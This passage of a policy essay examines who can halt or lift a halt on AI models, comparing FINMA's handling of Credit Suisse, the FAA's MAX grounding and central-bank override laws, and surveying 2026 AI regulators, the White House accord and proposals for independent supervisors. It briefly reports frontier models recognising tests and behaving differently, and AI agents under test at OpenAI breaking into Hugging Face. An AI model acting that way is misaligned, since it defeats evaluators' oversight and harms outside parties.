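The Swiss regulator FINMA could have withdrawn Credit Suisse's licence or forced it into a restructuring. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank and recorded 382 problems, 113 of which it classed as high or critical risks. It also completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank over about a decade. But a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that FINMA had let the bank use lenient capital rules from 2017, without which it would have fallen short of its capital requirements in 2022.

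Customers withdrew about 110 billion francs from Credit Suisse in the last three months of 2022. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss financial regulator FINMA and the Swiss central bank announced that the bank still met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later the government arranged the bank's sale to UBS.

FINMA never had a good moment to use its strongest powers. In calmer years, closing a bank as large as Credit Suisse over poor risk management would have seemed disproportionate. By March 2023, ministers feared that winding it up would set off an international financial crisis. FINMA also lacked some of the milder powers that foreign regulators have, including the power to fine a bank. Like the development team in the constructed example, Credit Suisse's managers had good reason to doubt that the threat of closure would ever be worth carrying out.

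### Why some halts lasted

Indecision prolonged the halts on the MAX and the virus projects, because the plane stayed grounded and the projects stayed unfunded until an official acted to end the halt. It kept Credit Suisse open, because closing the bank required an official to act. An AI regulator that has to approve each model would be in the same position as the FAA in 2020, while one that can only withdraw a model already on sale would be closer to FINMA's position.

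The halts that lasted were also ones the government could tolerate for years. Boeing could still sell planes under the production cap, and airlines could keep operating with other aircraft while the MAX was grounded. Scientists could apply for exemptions. By contrast, FINMA's last resort would have frightened depositors across Europe, and nobody had prepared the public for it.

Both American halts followed highly visible accidents, which is the most worrying part of the record for AI. The FAA waited until after the second crash to order its halt, even though it already had an estimate of 15 further crashes. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a regulator's main difficulty is starting a halt, and that it can then withstand a good deal of commercial pressure to lift it. If the first accident with an AI model were also the worst, a regulator that waited for an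 accident would act too late to prevent the greatest harm.

### Who can stop an AI model in December 2026?

Of the five main authorities on advanced AI in Europe, the United States and Britain, only the European Commission has an explicit power to halt a release, and none has an explicit power to halt training.

| Authority | Training | Internal use | Release | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
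| European Commission | No | Probably not | Yes, within the EU | Can evaluate models, require changes and fine companies |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Can only ask | Can only ask | Can only ask | Tests models by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Can only ask | Can only ask | Can only ask | Tests models by agreement |
| California | No | No | No | Can sue a company that breaks its own safety framework |
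| New York, from January 2027 | No | No | No | Similar to California's |

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require safeguards or order the model off the market. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. They apply to models on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches that market. The Commission could therefore keep a dangerous model from European customers, but it could hardly stop an American company from training the model or using it internally.

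In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to as late as December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products to as late as August 2028. The proposal did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. But it came after companies had complained that the rules were burdensome and that the technical standards weren't ready, and less than nine months before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

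The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to another voluntary framework, under which the government reviews frontier systems. The framework was still confidential in September, when *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it.

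American officials can evidently stop a release in other ways. The Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 immediately. No company safety body has publicly pulled a model already on sale that quickly. But the order was not published, so other developers could not learn from it which safeguards would keep their own models on the market.

Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the most experienced testers in any government, and leading developers let it examine models before release. But it has no statutory power to require this access, or to delay a release because of what it finds.

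California nearly enacted a stronger law in 2024. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the attorney general ask a court to intervene. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying by AI companies and investors. The state's later law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days but gives no official the power to halt anything.

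Something similar happened in New York. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version left out the ban. A company faces pressure to reverse a halt after someone orders it, but in both states opponents removed the power to stop a release before anyone could use it.

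A White House proposal would go further, overriding most state AI laws and creating no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Congress had not enacted the proposal when AGORA collected the document in July.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it independently. An independent committee of the board should oversee all of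 this and make sure problems get fixed.

The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

The signatories agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The wording on the board committee is weaker, since each company "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026),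 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord gives nobody the power to stop a model. An auditor can report a problem, but the company chooses the auditor and can presumably choose another next year. A board committee could decide that the only way to fix a problem is to halt training, but whether the company has to obey depends on its charter. The accord may matter most at companies such as Meta and Nvidia, which have had no well-known equivalent of OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust.

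Voluntary arrangements can become law. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks and only later became binding by statute. The accord suggests that it may eventually make sense to codify the measures. But companies that have signed a voluntary accord can also cite it as a reason not to pass a law.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

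On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would go much further. It would let the government block a release or a training run, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. His reason was that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains that government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological and cyber risks, loss of control and threats to national security. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, rather than waiting until release. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and block models that exceeded them without matching safeguards. Amodei had also considered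 limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer.

Amodei also wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. This would correct the main fault of the Commerce Department's June order. With a published process, a development team would know what it has to do before test day. Parekh describes the whole scheme as close to a licence to train. Such a licence would put the burden of delay on the company, as the FAA's grounding did, but only if the company needed the agency's approval before it began training.

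The waiting period would halt internal use automatically, so no official would need the courage to declare a popular model dangerous. Outside testers would have two or three months to look for problems. Anthropic's voluntary wait is only 14 days, presumably because its rivals have not promised to wait at all. But a fixed period also ends automatically, whether or not the testers have found a way to make the model safe. To extend the halt, the agency would have to use its blocking power, and an official would then face the difficult decision that the automatic start had avoided.

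David Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. He argued that large developers can easily afford audits and resident evaluators because they make a single family of models, whereas small companies that build many specialised models cannot. In October he had made a related complaint about a bill that Anthropic drafted. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) explains that the bill would have counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as frontier. Sacks expected the bill to cover many startups eventually, which is plausible because computing gets cheaper every year and the threshold would stay fixed.

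Capability thresholds answer part of this objection, because a small company's harmless model would not reach them, though the company might still have to pay for tests to prove it. VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards, so exempting every small developer would leave a gap. A sensible law could require large companies to fund small companies' tests through a levy.

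A regulator can also be captured by coming to depend on the companies it regulates, a risk Sacks did not emphasise. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the MAX. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software involved in both crashes. An AI agency that licensed testers paid by the developers could become dependent in the same way. This kind of capture would make halts rarer, whereas the kind Sacks describes might make them more common for all but the largest companies.

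OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. It called for shared limits on how capable AI may become, which companies could raise only as they proved their safeguards. Parekh observes that they named no government role and no means of enforcement, so the limits would depend on the same hard-to-verify conditional promises between rivals. Lifland criticises Amodei's plan because he thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China allows. He thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

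### Information, elections and a government that wants the models

A company's safety committee can act on a launch planned for the next day if it knows what is wrong. A regulator is usually slower, and it is further from the engineers, although OpenAI's committee may have known little more than the public about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei's resident evaluators would narrow the difference because they would see a company's work every day and could report to an agency.

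Better access solves only part of the problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and argues that oversight depends on officials being able to evaluate a system independently. The US Food and Drug Administration does well in this comparison. It reviews medical devices before sale, can recall them afterwards, and by early 2025 had authorised more than 1,250 that use AI. But most of those devices do one narrow task, and none used generative AI. Recent frontier models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, so an agency that had every document could still be misled. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement, but models that behave differently under test are a problem for regulators and company committees alike.

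A company has much less power over a regulator than over its own oversight body. Boeing could not cut the FAA's budget or dismiss its administrator. FINMA is funded by fees on the firms it supervises, but they cannot refuse to pay. If a halt also applies to domestic rivals, staff gain nothing by leaving for one, so the threat that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 would have much less force. Investors could still lobby, but they would have to persuade legislators or officials who also hear from other people.

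A government regulator's weak point is politics. In October 2023, Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. A statute is harder to undo. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. That slowness makes it hard to create an AI agency with real powers, but it would later make it hard to abolish one. It would not stop a president from dismissing the agency's members or telling them not to enforce the law.

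Elections can also bring in people who want stricter rules. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Parekh reports that the party's senators are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Any bill would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. An agency that one party created over the other's objections might be the first thing its opponents tried to weaken after the next election.

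A government may also want a dangerous model for itself. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines. He has good reason to worry about foreign governments stealing models, but equally good reason to want American spies to have the most capable ones.

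The pause on virus research had an exemption for national security, and an AI law would probably have one too. A regulator could then stop every company from selling its models while those companies kept training and running them for the military. Customers would see releases stop, but the most dangerous uses might continue in secret.

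## Who should be able to lift a halt, and on what terms?

A body that nobody could overrule, replace or abolish could hold out indefinitely against pressure to lift a halt, even a mistaken one. Suppose a faulty test puts a model's expected harm at 6 when it is really 1. A halt that gives up benefits of 10 then has a net loss of 9, and the loss grows if nobody may correct the error. People outside the company lose too, for instance when the halted model would have helped programmers repair security flaws that attackers were already using.

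Such a body would also hold great power without being elected. During the Depression, Australia's treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted the government to spend more, but the chair of the Commonwealth Bank, then the central bank, refused to lend it the money. The elected government could not overrule him, as an economist reminded senators in 2024, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*. In 1981 an official inquiry rejected full independence for the central bank because full independence would replace politicians' discretion with bureaucrats'.

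### When may a democracy hand over the decision?

Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that a democracy should give a decision to an independent agency only under four conditions:

- Society has settled what it wants.
- Legislators can state the objective reasonably clearly.
- Delegation would do a lot to solve a commitment problem.
- The officials would not have to make major choices about who gains and who loses.

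An AI halt meets the third condition when a development team could prepare safeguards but won't unless it expects a halt. It only partly meets the others. Almost everyone wants to avoid an AI catastrophe, but people disagree about how much risk to accept for new medicines or a lead over China. Halting one company's model also sends its customers to rivals. Tucker wants elected politicians to make large choices that create winners and losers like this, because the losers have no representative among the officials.

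A clear objective is the hardest condition to meet, because a safety body has no equivalent of an inflation target. Tucker complains that too few agencies have clear objectives, which leaves their officials to make choices about society's values. He also wants enough transparency for the public to judge how well an agency performs and, separately, how well politicians designed it. Outsiders could check whether the body had halted every model that reached a published threshold without the required safeguards, but the threshold might be too high or too low.

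A narrow job therefore comes much closer to passing Tucker's tests than a broad one. *Don't Take It for Granted* (Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl, 2025) describes how Canada divides the work. Every five years the government and the Bank of Canada agree on an inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and the bank alone decides how to meet it. Legislators could similarly set the capability thresholds for AI and the protection each requires, and leave a safety body to decide whether a particular model complies. Politicians would still decide how fast AI as a whole should advance. The thresholds would need revising much more often than every five years, though, and each revision would give companies another chance to lobby for weaker ones.

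Tucker adds that everyone should know in advance what happens when an agency reaches the limits of its powers in a crisis. For a halt, the crisis might be a loss far larger than legislators had imagined. Someone should then be able to lift the halt, but not so easily that they lift every halt.

### A strict official and a costly override

Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, found a way to combine the two. A government appoints a strict central banker, as Rogoff proposed, but keeps the power to overrule or dismiss the banker if it accepts a fixed loss. In ordinary times an override isn't worth that loss, so the banker's strictness keeps inflation low. After an extreme shock an override would be worth it, so the banker prevents one by moving just far enough towards the policy the government wants. Society does better than it would if the government could override the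 banker without any loss, or couldn't override the banker at all.

Suppose that, in the constructed example, a government loses 5 by overriding the body. If a halt causes a loss of 10 and prevents an expected harm of 6, lifting it gains the government only 4, so the halt stands. If the loss from halting rises to 15, the gain is 9 and the government lifts the halt. The body might still keep part of the halt by stopping only the most dangerous uses. If this prevented the same harm and caused a loss of 10 instead of 15, the government would again gain only 4 by lifting it, so the narrower halt would stand.

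The table uses the earlier case in which safeguards fail at the last moment for one model in ten, and halting that model would lose 30. The official here is strict enough to halt it anyway.

| Cost of an override | What happens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The government lifts every halt, so the team never builds safeguards | 6 |
| 5 | The team builds safeguards, and the government lifts the halt only in the emergency | 3.1 |
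| No override is possible | The team builds safeguards, and the halt stands even in the emergency | 5 |

The loss of 3.1 falls to 2.6 if the official expects the override and lifts the halt first, as Lohmann's banker would. Any override cost between 4 and 24 deters an override in the ordinary cases but allows one in the emergency, so nobody has to set the cost precisely or find an official who is exactly strict enough.

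The power to lift a halt should belong to someone outside the company's management, who can disregard losses that the company brought on itself. A chief executive who gives a harm of 6 half its weight counts it as 3, and so gains 7 by lifting a halt that loses 10. A cost of 5 for overriding won't prevent this. Managers can also deliberately increase the loss from a halt, for example by promising the model to customers before the safety test. If those promises raise the loss from 10 to 12, even a government that counts everyone's losses will lift the halt.

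### Overrides in Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Canada's override grew out of a dispute between John Diefenbaker's government and James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada. Coyne had criticised the government in speeches, and the government had called his policy too restrictive. In May 1961 it introduced a bill to declare his job vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill but the Senate rejected it. Coyne resigned anyway. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on condition that the government clarify who had the final say over monetary policy, which led to an amendment in 1967.

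Under section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act*, the finance minister can give the bank a written directive, which it must obey, after consulting the governor and getting the cabinet's approval. The directive must be in specific terms and for a specified period. The government must publish it at once and normally lay it before Parliament within 15 days. No government had issued one when the Fraser Institute's *Ottawa threatening Bank of Canada's independent image* appeared. Issuing one would cause a crisis because, as Kronick and colleagues note, people have understood a directive to trigger the governor's immediate resignation.

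Australia's equivalent is section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act. The treasurer makes a recommendation to the Governor-General, who can set the bank's policy by order on ministers' advice. InDaily Queensland's *Jim Chalmers wants to create a completely independent Reserve Bank* (2023) explains that the treasurer must inform the House of Representatives within 15 sitting days. Parliament also receives statements from the government and the bank about how they came to disagree. No Australian government has used the power either.

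In 2023 an official review recommended repealing section 11, which lets the government overrule the Reserve Bank of Australia, arguing that a government could use it as a threat. Jim Chalmers, the treasurer, agreed, but former governors and prominent economists objected, as Johnston reported in *Former governors want power to overrule RBA to stay*. The Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* quotes one of them, Ian Macfarlane, who led the bank from 1996 to 2006, as warning that without section 11, a government in a crisis would rush through "hastily put together legislation" with fewer safeguards. Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, expected ministers to put private pressure on board members instead.

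The government dropped the repeal in November 2024 to win the Greens' votes for its other reforms. The Act as passed removed only the section's first subsection and left the override in place (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). Nick McKim, the Greens' treasury spokesman, was relieved that the treasurer would keep "the power to cut interest rates", according to *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure* (Mckenzie, 2024). Macfarlane had defended the same clause as a protection for the bank's independence, suitable for a crisis once or twice a century.

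Section 12 of the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989*, as later amended, let the government give the central bank different economic objectives for up to 12 months, but the bank still decided how to pursue them. The government could extend the order by up to 12 months at a time if it did so before the order ran out. Otherwise the normal objectives applied again. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* keeps a similar power. No New Zealand government appears to have used either version.

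### Why governments leave these powers alone

Publicity is probably one reason. A minister who privately persuades a governor to cut interest rates can blame the governor if inflation follows, but one who publicly orders the cut cannot. In Australia, voters could also read the bank's side of the argument. Macfarlane called the process "very politically demanding" and was not surprised that nobody had used it.

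A less comforting explanation, based on Lohmann's model, is that central banks give way just enough to make an override unnecessary. Macfarlane recalled that senior Reserve Bank officials talked about section 11 a lot, which fits either account. An unused override therefore doesn't prove that a central bank has been free of pressure. Ministers can also apply pressure in other ways. In September 2023, Canada's finance minister and three provincial premiers commented publicly on the central bank's decision to keep its interest rate at 5 per cent.

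An AI override would need stricter timing, with Parliament told before it takes effect. A central bank can reverse a bad interest rate at its next meeting, but a company may be unable to undo the release of a dangerous model. Kronick and colleagues propose a similar rule for Canada, requiring the finance minister to bring a motion to Parliament before issuing a directive. Opposition parties could then question it, and investors could react. An AI version could require the government to publish its reasons some days before the halt ended, while keeping details of any unrepaired security flaw confidential.

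A formal override could even strengthen OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The nonprofit's full board can probably already reverse the committee's decisions, and no published rule requires it to explain why. Requiring the board to publish its reasons alongside the committee's objections would make a reversal harder.

This works only if there is no easier way to get the same result. The governor of Canada's central bank serves a seven-year term "during good behaviour", and Kronick and colleagues expect a dismissal to be slow and open to legal challenge. A president who could dismiss the members of an American AI agency at will would have little reason to use a politically damaging override.

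### A supervisor whom the company doesn't pay

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing an independent team inside each laboratory. The laboratories would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so no company would pay its own supervisors. The person who can stop work would not report to the chief executive. This power would cover a short published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set capability level, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the company's board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

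In an emergency the supervisor could order a short stop, which only the independent body could extend. The company would have the right to a fast appeal. If someone overrode the stop, the public would learn that person's name and reasons. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act, for later review.

A company should appeal a halt if it thinks the supervisor misread the evidence. An override is different because the person ordering it may accept the evidence and decide to take the risk anyway. Keeping the two separate makes it harder for an executive to present a willingness to take risks as a disagreement about test results.

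The proposal has a gap at its most important point, because it is hard to see how the independent body it outlines could decide within days whether to extend an emergency stop. The body would have five to seven members, who would serve three-year terms and whom only their colleagues could remove. No contributor could provide more than 20 per cent of its money. It would only judge companies' public answers about who controls their systems, with updates every six months, and would have no power to stop anything. Deciding whether to extend a stop would take technical staff and a legal power that the outline doesn't provide.

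The scheme would also begin as a contract, and a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw. Withdrawing would in effect let the company lift the halt itself, so the penalty for leaving has to exceed what the company would gain by resuming. Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to insist on supervision, which would make leaving expensive. They also suggest that the stops take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed. No company would then have to bind itself alone, but nobody could stop anything until enough rivals had joined. They accept that the arrangement will eventually need a law. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have some interest in the scheme's success.

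### What has to happen before a halt ends?

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which argued for having the option of a worldwide pause in case AI systems become able to design their own successors. Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore replied that month (Hahn, *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*). He noted that Anthropic had acknowledged that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but had not specified any of these. He asked what alignment research would have to achieve before work resumed, how well people would have to understand what happens inside the models, and who would verify it. He wrote that a pause without such conditions is "merely a deferral".

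Anthropic was arguing for an international option and could reasonably have left some of the details to negotiators. But Hahn's objection also applies to the halts that AI companies ordered later in the year, and those companies did not have that excuse.

The condition for ending a halt is easy to write when the fault is known. Anthropic could restore Fable 5, for example, once it had blocked the method of bypassing the model's safeguards. Writing one is much harder when people fear that a model has aims of its own, because no existing test would show whether it does. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest setting conditions for the review in such cases. Before the next step, the company would have to complete certain tests, investigate any serious incidents, and either resolve the remaining uncertainties or openly accept them. They compare this to medical trials, in which researchers write down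 beforehand what will count as success.

They acknowledge that this still leaves room for judgement, since someone has to decide whether the review is complete. They would give that decision to the supervisor, because a company could otherwise declare the review finished as soon as it wanted to launch. They also concede that a review can finish on time and still be wrong.

### Who has to prove what?

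Some reviews will end without a clear answer, and the default then determines whether the halt continues. A halt can lapse unless the safety body renews it, which requires the body to prove that the danger remains, or it can last until the company shows that the model is safe.

When the evidence about a model's risk is inconclusive, the default decides whether the model is released. Suppose a disaster would cause 600 units of harm and another month of halting would lose 2 units of benefit. The extra month is worthwhile if it removes more than a one-in-300 chance of disaster. After months of tests, the experts can say only that the chance is between one in 1,000 and one in 100. If the halt lapses by default, the oversight body has to show that the chance is above one in 300. It can't, so the company releases the model. If the halt continues by default, the company has to show that the chance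 is below one in 300. It can't do that either, so the halt continues.

There is a good argument for making the company prove that its model is safe, because it has the model, the test results and the engineers. If the halt lapses by default, the company can gain by handing over evidence slowly. But nobody can fully prove that a general-purpose model is safe, particularly one that behaves differently when it recognises a test. A temporary halt could then become a permanent ban that no legislator voted for, and the officials responsible would never have to justify it.

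Frequent renewals make officials explain themselves more often, but they also give opponents more chances to end the halt. A halt that lapses every two weeks needs 12 renewals to last six months. If each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the halt has a 28 per cent chance of lasting that long. If it lapses every three months instead, it needs one renewal and has a 90 per cent chance of lasting six months.

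The burden of proof could also shift during the halt. A supervisor might start a short emergency stop on reasonable suspicion, since few facts would be available so early. To extend it, the independent body would give the company a written list of questions that only the company could answer, and the halt would continue until the company answered them. The body would then have to show that a serious danger remained or let the halt end. This would keep the company from gaining by staying silent and stop the body from prolonging the halt with new demands.

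The default should also depend on what the halt covers. If a company lets people download a model, it can never take back every copy, so there is a strong case for requiring evidence of safety before that kind of release. A model that runs only on the company's own servers is less of a problem because the company can withdraw it, though it can't undo harm the model has already caused. Mistakes during training and internal use can be just as hard to undo, even though halts on those stages look the easiest to reimpose if they lapse too soon. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under test at OpenAI.
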